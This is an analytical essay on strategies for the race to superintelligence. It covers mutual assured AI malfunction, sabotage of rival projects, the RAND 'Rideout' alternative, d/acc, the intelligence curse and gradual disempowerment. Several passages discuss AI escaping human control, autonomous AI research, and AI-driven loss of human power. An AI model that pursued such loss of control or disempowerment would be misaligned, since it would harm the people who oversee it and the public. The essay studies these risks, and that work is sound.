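A national project, a coalition of democracies and a joint international project would each put one group in the lead, and that group would then have to persuade everyone else to accept its position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted that rival powers would refuse and would threaten to sabotage any project that might give one country sole control of superintelligence. They thought governments could turn these threats into a fairly stable form of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear superpower can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

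Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Eric Schmidt is a slightly surprising co-author, because two months earlier his policy group had urged American "domination" of AGI. But in its memo the group also asked for ways to disable hostile AGI systems, and MAIM is roughly the situation that results when every great power has that ability.

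### Success and failure are both threats

Suppose Chinese officials believe that an American company is about to hand its research over to AI. If the Americans keep control of the resulting AI, they may soon have weapons that can defeat China's nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, the AI may threaten China as much as the United States. China has a reason to stop the project either way, so it doesn't need to know whether the Americans have solved alignment. Tegmark and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether anyone could win a race to AGI, but a Chinese official who believed either of them would want to interfere with the American effort.

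*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", defined as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. A recursion could let one country leap ahead. It is also a likely way to lose control, because people would supervise very little of the work.

Rivals could respond with espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on AI facilities. A state would escalate gradually, so that each step warned its rival and gave it a chance to back down. The paper presents itself as an analysis of a dynamic that may soon exist, like strategists' work on MAD, and not as a call to attack anyone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that it makes both a prediction that states will behave this way by default and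 a recommendation that governments try to make the resulting balance more stable. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the outcome too dangerous to encourage.

"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because the plan assumes that rivals would stand by while the United States gained the power to dominate them. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and neither Germany nor Japan could have reached it. An AGI project would need data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and American labs are poorly protected against foreign spies. Merging the labs under government control would also make Washington's intentions much clearer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that other countries could regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and sabotaging it as self-defence.

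Aschenbrenner could reply that a government project would protect itself far better than a company can. That may be true once the defences are finished. But they would take time to build and would slow the research, and a rival that saw them being built would know it had to act before they were finished.

### Keeping AI from terrorists and keeping up with rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with non-proliferation and competitiveness in what it calls a "Multipolar Strategy". Deterrence works against governments because they have AI facilities to lose. A terrorist group that wants help designing a disease has no data centre to threaten, so the great powers would also have to keep advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from such groups. The United States and China could each do this for its own reasons, without becoming allies. Competitiveness covers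 ordinary sources of national strength, such as making AI chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan. A country that keeps up in AI has less to fear from its rivals, and so less reason to sabotage them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence is hard to reconcile with non-proliferation. Security at AGI projects would have to be strong enough to stop theft by criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt the projects. Intelligence services are more capable than criminals, so some level of security could probably meet both requirements. But security weak enough to allow Chinese sabotage may also allow Chinese theft, which could spread the technology further.

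Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect to block superintelligence permanently. They hope deterrence will hold until the rival powers can let AI improve itself slowly and under supervision, with none of them far ahead.

### How likely sabotage has to be

Suppose a state gains W if its bid for superintelligence succeeds, loses L if a rival sabotages it, and gets H by holding back. If s is the chance of sabotage, bidding is better on average when

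(1 − s)W − sL > H

The threat therefore deters the state only if s is at least (W − H) / (W + L). The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Case | W | L | H | Chance of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 10 | 4 | 2 | About 57% |
| Huge prize | 100 | 4 | 2 | About 94% |
| Huge prize, harsh punishment | 100 | 72 | 2 | About 57% |
| Huge prize, generous reward for restraint | 100 | 4 | 41 | About 57% |
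| Holding back as costly as sabotage | 10 | 4 | −4 | 100% |

A very large prize weakens deterrence because even a small chance of winning it is worth a lot. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the prize as something close to world domination, which gives rivals a reason to stop a bid for it but also makes the bid harder to deter. David Abecassis raises this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, and doubts that a delay would deter a government that believed its survival was at stake.

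A rival could compensate with a harsher punishment, as in the third row, but that would mean attacking things other than the AI project, which Abecassis considers far more likely to lead to a wider war. A reward for restraint is safer. MacAskill's offer of profits and security guarantees to countries that stay out of the race would raise H, but the reward would have to be huge to match a huge prize.

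The danger of losing control may strengthen deterrence more than either. Suppose that a bid that escapes sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of producing an AI nobody can control, which would mean a loss of 200. A prize of 100 is then worth only 10 on average (70 minus 60), and the chance of sabotage needed falls back to about 57 per cent. So deterrence should be much easier between governments that take this danger seriously. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of formal games and finds that shared risks of this kind could create conditions for cooperation.

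Leaders don't decide by averages alone. Abecassis accepts, as Bostrom did, that a cautious government might give up a gamble that was favorable on average if it would probably fail, but thinks fear or ambition could also make leaders unusually reckless.

The last row of the table represents an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) at RAND. Eight days after the strategy appeared, they argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival sabotages. If so, the state does better on average by continuing, unless sabotage is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can do some good even against a determined state, which might switch to less risky methods or divert money from research to protection. They could add that the state only has to give up recursion. It can go on building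 and selling other AI, so it should lose much less by holding back than RAND supposes, unless it expects its rival to race anyway.

### Spotting the danger in time

To sabotage a bid, the rival has to notice it, decide to act, and succeed. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 51 per cent, which is too low to deter even a bid for a modest prize. Deterring a bid for a huge prize would require a chance of just over 98 per cent at each step.

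Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could reliably notice a rival's progress towards superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he argues that intelligence agencies can count chips and watch data centres without learning how close a project is to superintelligence, because better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built far more cheaply than leading American ones, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. The agencies would also have to follow many labs, some with several sites, and progress might come in sudden bursts.

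Arnold worries that the United States could misjudge China's progress in either direction. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might think it was racing for superintelligence and attack needlessly. If Washington missed a new kind of model, China might win before anyone responded. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to do so. Even the spying could make things worse, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the results.

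Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also say that poor information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. This is true, but a government committed to pre-emption has one more reason to act on poor information. Their better argument is that governments could use the leverage of deterrence to obtain inspections and other checks on how data centres are used. Abecassis finds this circular at the start, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them.

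### Where to draw the line

A government that does notice what its rival is doing still has to decide whether the rival's actions justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. Abecassis thinks this comes too late, since a country might get from there to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. He also expects AI to take over research gradually, so a country could move towards full automation in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Amodei's account of 2026, in which AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, fits this pattern.

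An earlier line would have to cover much more. A model that is very good at programming is probably also useful for AI research, and developers often can't predict how capable a model will be or how much they will improve it after training. Governments would therefore struggle to ban the dangerous models and keep the useful ones. Abecassis would draw the line at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. This would delay advanced AI as a whole and many of its benefits, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to keep most of those benefits.

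Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the country's power grid. They add that rivals could clarify their limits through regular talks or, if those failed, through early steps on the escalation ladder. The grid is a weak comparison, because everyone would notice a national power cut, whereas an automated research programme might look like a busy data centre. A government may also mistake an early step, meant as a warning, for the start of a war.

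### Delay or defeat

Developers can often restore damaged software from a copy, and they can spread their work over several sites. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, people playing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down. Even unrestricted attacks never stopped AI development in the limited number of games he had seen. A state can also try again after sabotage. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each AI project, a state that tries three times has nearly an even chance of succeeding at least once.

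Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced projects need chips worth billions of dollars, housed in enormous buildings and supplied through a fragile chain of factories. For now this is a good answer to the claim that nobody can disrupt software, because a copied model still needs somewhere to run. It would weaken if developers learned to do the same work with fewer chips or in scattered data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence, warns that better protection could also rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, and the balance would be dangerously unstable.

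Rival powers have less reason to deter each other, though, if they can copy each other's AI very easily. A Lawfare article on the race metaphor argues that digital technology spreads so quickly that neither the United States nor China would keep a large advantage for long. If so, a state that attacked its rival's AI project would risk war to prevent a temporary lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja's example of pre-emption in practice, the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme, has not been encouraging. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away had not succeeded by November 2026. A delay might still satisfy Hendrycks and Khoja, who only want to gain some years. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons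 to retaliate with.

### The danger of a hair trigger

The RAND writers' main objection is that two nuclear powers would stand ready to attack each other over something neither can measure. Michael Mazarr, one of the three, restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the most serious version of the threat isn't believable. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Meanwhile, each government would grow more suspicious of the other, in what the commentary calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

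Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence itself would cause the suspicion. They argue that an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. Because its own AI industry is weak, Russia might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing other countries' models. They also argue that without agreed limits, governments would pre-empt one another in a panic, whereas MAIM would give them warnings, channels for talks and eventually inspections. Washington and Beijing have at least started talking, since AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

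So would China really attack American AI projects, and would the United States give way? Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Delaney, shows that MAIM needs both. China has to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States has to prefer giving up some AI development to a war with China. Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument:

- He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
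- If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, but even an optimistic 80 per cent for each would give only about 51 per cent. No government should rely on a rival's restraint at those odds. A government planning a national AGI project would also be unwise to ignore a one-in-four chance of a serious and successful attack on it.

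Delaney separately considers whether this outcome is desirable. MAIM looks better to someone who thinks alignment needs a long slowdown, and worse to someone who thinks nuclear war would ruin humanity's long-term future. Its appeal also depends on how much worse a future under American domination would be than one shared with China. Someone who wants MAIM to work should leave data centres somewhat exposed, while someone who wants the United States to race ahead should protect them.

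### Riding out the transition

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the others. The larger danger would be a series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist spreading a new disease or an AI causing serious harm without anyone's instructions. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild example of such an incident.

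Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" combines promises of restraint with better intelligence on China's AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. The United States would disperse, protect and duplicate its AI facilities so that no single attack could disable them all. It would also strengthen its power and water systems, cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans and methods for controlling AI. Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, which stayed cold because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither gained anything by attacking first.

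Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, build on the same Cold War lesson. Mueller also co-wrote the 2025 commentary. They want to make the American AI industry hard to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win it or slow it down, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible once advanced AI exists. Another RAND paper, from July 2026, argues that resilience could also be a competitive advantage, because a country that handled AI accidents well might overtake one that had taken an early lead.

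In terms of the earlier calculation, MAIM is meant to raise s, the chance of sabotage, and Rideout is meant to lower W, the value of winning. Suppose the prize is 100 and the chance of sabotage is 80 per cent. With L and H still at 4 and 2, a bid is worth 16.8 on average, so the state makes it. If its rivals' defences reduced the prize to 10, the state would hold back even if the chance of sabotage fell to 60 per cent, because the bid would be worth only 1.6, less than H. That result matters because every country that protects its AI facilities also makes its own bid harder to sabotage.

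The two strategies differ mainly over that side effect. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like preparations for a bid, and think a heavily defended, secretive race would cause panic. Mazarr thinks countries will feel calmer when nobody can cripple them. Which of them is right depends on whether defences against a superintelligent adversary can work. They probably could if superintelligence came slowly and defenders had AI nearly equal to the attacker's. But if one country gained years of weapons progress in months, its rivals would have given up sabotage for protection that failed. Rideout would also do little to stop a developer from losing control of its own AI, since it leaves the pace of development alone.

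### Giving more countries a veto

The multi-sovereign plan, which would place most advanced computing under an international organisation, is meant to make deterrence less dependent on the United States and China. Most of the chips would sit in a few known facilities, so members could see how they were used. The organisation could cut off a country that broke the rules. Separately, a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote to shut computing down remotely, so that a large group of countries couldn't protect a dangerous project of its own. Individual states would also keep the option of using force in an extreme case, which is meant to guard against somebody taking over the organisation.

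This would do much to solve the problem of detection, but only after the great powers had put their most valuable technology where others could switch it off. To press the United States and China to join, the plan would have France, Britain, the European Union or other willing states set out in advance what might make them intervene. RAND researchers doubt that even a superpower could make such threats believable. A minority able to shut down everyone's AI could also use that power to demand concessions unrelated to safety.

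### Preventing a decisive advantage

MAIM does not resolve Amodei's worry that governments in a balance of power could still repress their own people. If it works, it protects everyone from American domination, including the Chinese Communist Party. Its supporters can reply that trying to dominate China might start a nuclear war, and that Beijing would be unlikely to accept a slowdown it expected to end in its own removal.

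MAIM requires less trust than the other strategies, because a government that can see and interrupt what a rival is doing doesn't have to believe the rival's promises. It also departs further from the older argument for a single decision-maker. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both a national monopoly on superintelligence and a pivotal act by one team, and hope that several powers can solve the safety problem together by restraining one another.

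They agree with Aschenbrenner, just as strongly, that a lead in AGI would bring a great advantage. But they conclude that America's rivals therefore won't let it win, and that every great power should help prevent anyone from getting such a lead. If Mazarr is right that progress will be too gradual and uneven for one country to dominate, sabotage would risk a war to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. If they are right, rivals have good reason to intervene, but the advantage would be so large that a government might try to gain it anyway.

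## The case for many centres of power

Deterrence could leave two or three governments in control of advanced AI, each safe from the others and free to do as it liked at home. Pluralists want to divide power over it more widely, among smaller countries, companies, communities and citizens. They make four different arguments, and someone may accept one and reject the rest.

### Defence without a protector

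Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network that thousands of computers run without a central operator. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that most new technology has been enormously beneficial and that even a ten-year delay does great harm, but that AI deserves unusual care. He doubts that profit-seeking will produce the best technologies, so he thinks people have to choose a direction. He recommends d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

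Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them. Clean indoor air and quick vaccine production would limit an engineered disease whoever released it, and better software security would make hacking harder. He expects political benefits too, because where defending is easy, small communities can look after themselves without a strong protector who may end up ruling them. This is an alternative to the global authority that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world might need.

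Buterin also ran polls asking whether people would prefer a ten-year delay or a monopoly if a technology were too dangerous to release to everyone. An overwhelming majority chose the delay on all three platforms and for all three possible monopolists. His followers are not a representative sample, since many of them presumably like decentralisation.

Two days later, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that safety is a public good that markets undersupply, and that Buterin doesn't explain who would pay for it. For example, an air filter in a restaurant protects everyone its customers meet afterwards, but only the restaurant pays for it.

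By January 2025 Buterin thought defensive technology would not be enough by itself. "We can't just accelerate the good," Bitcoinist quotes him as writing. Coinlive summarises two further proposals he made. One would make the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. The other is a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a fresh authorisation every week, and the bodies could not authorise one country's chips without authorising everyone's. A supporter of decentralisation would not normally want a global off switch like this, but its holders could only stop everyone at once, so it would be much less useful to a would-be ruler than most central powers.

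### Buterin and Alexander on the good guys

The advances of 2026 have not changed Buterin's mind about monopolies. He restated his position that November in a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that worried employees should quit and careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He would most like a global pause lasting decades. If nobody can arrange one, his fallback is "Plan C", in which the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, stop together just short of superintelligence, use their whole lead to work on alignment, and release their AI just before a careless rival catches up.

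Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. He thinks that people who expect AI to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want all of humanity to share it, while those who expect it to be able to destroy the world within three years should be appalled that anyone is racing to build it. His main objection to Plan C is moral. He argues that a group should act in ways that would still make the world better if every other group did the same, because any group can believe that it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports a practical version of this objection, that if several laboratories followed Plan C, each would see the others as a danger and they would race.

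Buterin says that Plan C is functionally the same as an openly nationalist plan to get ahead and stay there. That goes too far, because a company that uses its lead to work on safety acts quite differently from one that uses it to give orders. Still, outsiders can't tell beforehand which kind of company they are dealing with, and they have no say under Plan C. Alexander's best reply is that if the careful companies drop out, the careless ones will win, and d/acc does not fully solve that problem.

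As an alternative, Buterin would distribute defensive tools widely and physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Splitting the weights resembles the divided keys in MacAskill's plan for an international project. Buterin also sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, since a country that depends on a few closed American companies has little protection against those companies. He says he has only "medium confidence" in these views.

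### Keeping people necessary

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry less about attacks than about what happens to ordinary people once AGI can do their jobs. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. A government that lives on oil money doesn't need a healthy, educated population to tax, so it has less reason to build schools or tolerate opposition. If AI did nearly all the work, every government and large company would be in a similar position.

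Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring fewer junior staff and eventually replacing senior ones. People would lose bargaining power along with their wages. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire, but this gives them leverage only while somebody needs them. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear an army of machines that would not refuse orders. Drago and Laine extend that worry to the whole economy, and it applies to elected governments as well as dictatorships.

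Some countries have found oil without being ruined by it. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed its citizens' work.

Drago and Laine propose three remedies. The first is to develop defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control. This is close to d/acc, which they discuss in an interview with the podcast Bankless. The second is to spread AI that makes individuals more productive, which Drago has tried to put into practice. According to *Luke Drago*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS, he co-founded Workshop Labs to build models aligned with their individual users, and the company has since joined Thinking Machines, another AI company. The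 third is to strengthen democracy while people still have some leverage.

Tools like these keep people necessary only if a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. People can still contribute tacit knowledge, the skill they get from experience and never write down, which Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025) lists among the barriers to automation. In chess, a strong player with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but now the human adds almost nothing. If other work goes the same way, people will have to rely on votes and on owning part of the AI economy, and they would be wise to secure both before they lose the power to strike.

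### Living with disagreement

Yudkowsky hoped a machine could work out what humanity would want on reflection. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, doubt that there is a single answer. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They question the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction. They would replace the moral axiom too, because many disagreements seem to survive any amount of education and debate.

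The quilt comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing one together. Each patch is a community with its own norms, and the stitches are things like courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which let people live together without agreeing. For AI, Leibo and colleagues recommend four principles:

- **Contextual grounding.** An AI should know enough about its situation to behave appropriately. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from a technical support assistant, even if both run on the same model.
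- **Community customisation.** Communities should be able to shape the AI they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation.** The AI should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority, and none should have all of it.

The last principle bears most directly on plans for a single leading power. Leibo and colleagues expect both people and AIs to seek power, and think it may be impossible to train this out of them. They think the real danger is one party or tight coalition gaining overwhelming power. They would therefore put more effort into institutions that keep any one group from dominating, and less into finding perfect values for one AI.

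They also object on practical grounds to plans that treat preventing extinction as a goal everyone shares. Any definite plan has to specify who bears the costs and which parts of human life matter most, and people disagree about both. Without early support from enough of them, a plan may never start, and if it does, countries may leave others to pay for it. China's response to Amodei's proposals is a fair example.

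Many of the stitches depend on a powerful actor, which is a weakness in the proposal. Leibo and colleagues mention that the American federal government had to enforce desegregation after the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Nobody could enforce a ruling against the United States or China in the same way. Leibo and colleagues would also let the company that provides the underlying model set its basic safety rules, which might leave a few companies with a great deal of power.

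### No single moment to win

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that the race has a finishing line. They use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They separate the invention of a technology from innovation, in which people turn it into useful products, and from diffusion, in which society adopts the products. A review in Jotwell, a journal for legal scholars, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and law firms' decision to buy the tool.

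Each stage has its own pace, and the last is usually slow. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful. A country with a better model would then gain little at first, and its rivals would have years to copy the model and perhaps make better use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose keeping AI in a few trusted hands, which would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer to make society more resilient.

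Many readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these readers may have misunderstood it, because one release is weak evidence about the long-term course of AI. The same reasoning applies to the surprising advances of 2026, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute their view. A computer can check a proof, and people can use it without reorganising an institution such as a hospital.

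Whether AI is a normal technology was still under debate in May 2026, when Thompson (2026) called it the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is convincing for hospitals and courts, but much less so for AI research and weapons. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for the target to adopt anything, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI research and weapons. They can reply that research still needs slow experiments and that armies are large institutions that change slowly, which is true of most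 armies in peacetime.

### What smaller countries can bargain with

Sharing power among states could mean that each country builds its own advanced AI, but very few could afford to. More modestly, it could mean that no country can cut another off from AI without losing something it needs.

AI power is far from evenly distributed today. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a world with two AI powers. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had about 10 per cent.

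Segal says that the middle powers, which for him include the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, hope to become strong in some part of the supply chain, such as energy, chips, data centres or talent. They also hope that using AI well throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it, which is the diffusion argument applied to countries. He isn't sure that this is more than a "pipe dream". If the best models keep getting more expensive, or begin to improve themselves, the middle powers may never catch up.

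Other countries do have things to bargain with. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, the Gulf states have energy and money, South Korea makes memory chips, and India and the European Union are large markets that American companies would hate to lose. But threats to withhold these would work slowly. If the Dutch stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories would have trouble expanding, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. An embargo might take years to matter, while Aschenbrenner expects the decisive part of the race to take months. The threats would be more effective if several countries made them together, well before anyone had superintelligence.

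So far, most of these countries have chosen to join the American supply chain through Pax Silica, which improves their access to American technology but makes a joint threat less likely. Canada has tried to talk to both sides. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for global AI governance, including monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents. In its summary of the meeting, Canada promised closer cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable, EconoTimes reported.

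Smaller countries also have to bargain with companies. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal warns that a company could deny a weaker state access to its models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Even the Pentagon has had a dispute with an AI company. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after they disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, although American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time.

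Open-weight models are probably the cheapest protection against being cut off from AI. A country that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever its maker or an American president decides. The model may be somewhat worse than the best closed ones, and the country still needs chips to run it, but it gives the country a fallback in negotiations.

### If attackers have the advantage

Buterin's argument is weaker if some technologies favour attackers. Someone who releases a disease needs to infect only a few people, while defenders have to protect everybody. Hacking has similar problems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state, and that the company soon launched Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Everyone else was fortunate that the first company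 to develop this capability was inclined to warn them.

A more alarming case came in December, when American security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*. The details were still unclear. He adds that AI will produce capabilities nobody considered in advance, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is awkward for Buterin, since cryptography is one of his favourite defensive tools.

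He can reply that the remedy is also cryptography. A better encryption method is almost free to copy, and once it is on every phone and server, nobody has to be trusted to guard them. A lead can provide time for this, but the protection comes from millions of organisations upgrading their own systems. This reply works if they upgrade promptly. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think they won't. Hospitals and water companies are slow to adopt new technology, including new defences, while a small group of hackers can adopt it in an afternoon. If diffusion is this slow, the case for d/acc is weaker.

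AI itself may also be an exception. In 2025 Buterin criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, for underestimating how well people could defend themselves with the advanced technology it assumes. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replied that weaker AIs might be misaligned without causing disaster, but that the most powerful ones must not be. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, challenged Buterin to write his own version that included the defences people could start building now. This was a reasonable request, because d/acc is more plausible against diseases and software bugs than against an opponent that can invent new kinds of attack.

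### More holders, more chances of misuse

Suppose each holder of a dangerous AI has a probability p of using it for a catastrophic attack in a given year, and each attack has a probability q of getting past the defences. If the n holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − pq)<sup>n</sup>

Let p be one in a thousand and suppose there are no defences, so q is 1. Ten holders then produce about a 1 per cent risk, and a thousand holders about 63 per cent. To reduce the risk from a thousand holders to 1 per cent, defences would have to stop 99 per cent of attacks. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much d/acc has to achieve if access is very wide. Publishing a model's weights permanently gives far more than a thousand people access to it.

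Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't reveal whether it is for advertising or fraud, but email filters and banks have more information. This approach works better for crimes that need many steps than for weapons that need few. Pluralists can also argue that the formula counts only one kind of disaster. A single holder means fewer chances of misuse, but if that holder does misuse the AI, perhaps to seize power in its own country, nobody else can resist. Pluralists don't all have to favour complete openness. Several companies and governments could hold the most dangerous models while everyone had the rest.

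### When everyone hands decisions to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that dividing power could make worse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people because they depend on people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People have some deliberate control over these systems through voting and shopping, but much of their influence comes from doing the work.

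AI could remove that influence without a sudden takeover. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and may go bankrupt. Governments face the same pressure from each other. As automation approaches, people have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which makes replacing them more attractive. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer direct the economy. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Voters may find it hard to stop this change, because companies that profit from it can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

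Kulveit and colleagues' argument begins much like Drago and Laine's intelligence curse. But Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who no longer need everyone else, while Kulveit and colleagues think that everyone, including the powerful, could lose control even if each AI does what its owner intends. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this.

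Pluralists can point out that competitors often follow common rules. Food companies compete fiercely without poisoning their customers, partly because the law binds their rivals too. A country could also reserve certain decisions for people. But if that made it weaker than its neighbours, it would need them to adopt the same rule, and such treaties are hard to get. So the objection gives pluralists a strong reason to want agreements between the many centres of power.

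It gives much less support to a single power. A world government would have no rivals forcing it to automate, but it might automate anyway to save money. It would then need its citizens as little as any national government would. It would be safer only if it chose to keep people in charge and never reversed that choice.

The process might also be less smooth than this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment or a serious accident might provoke a backlash long before that loss was complete. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that by then voters might have much less power to act on their anger.

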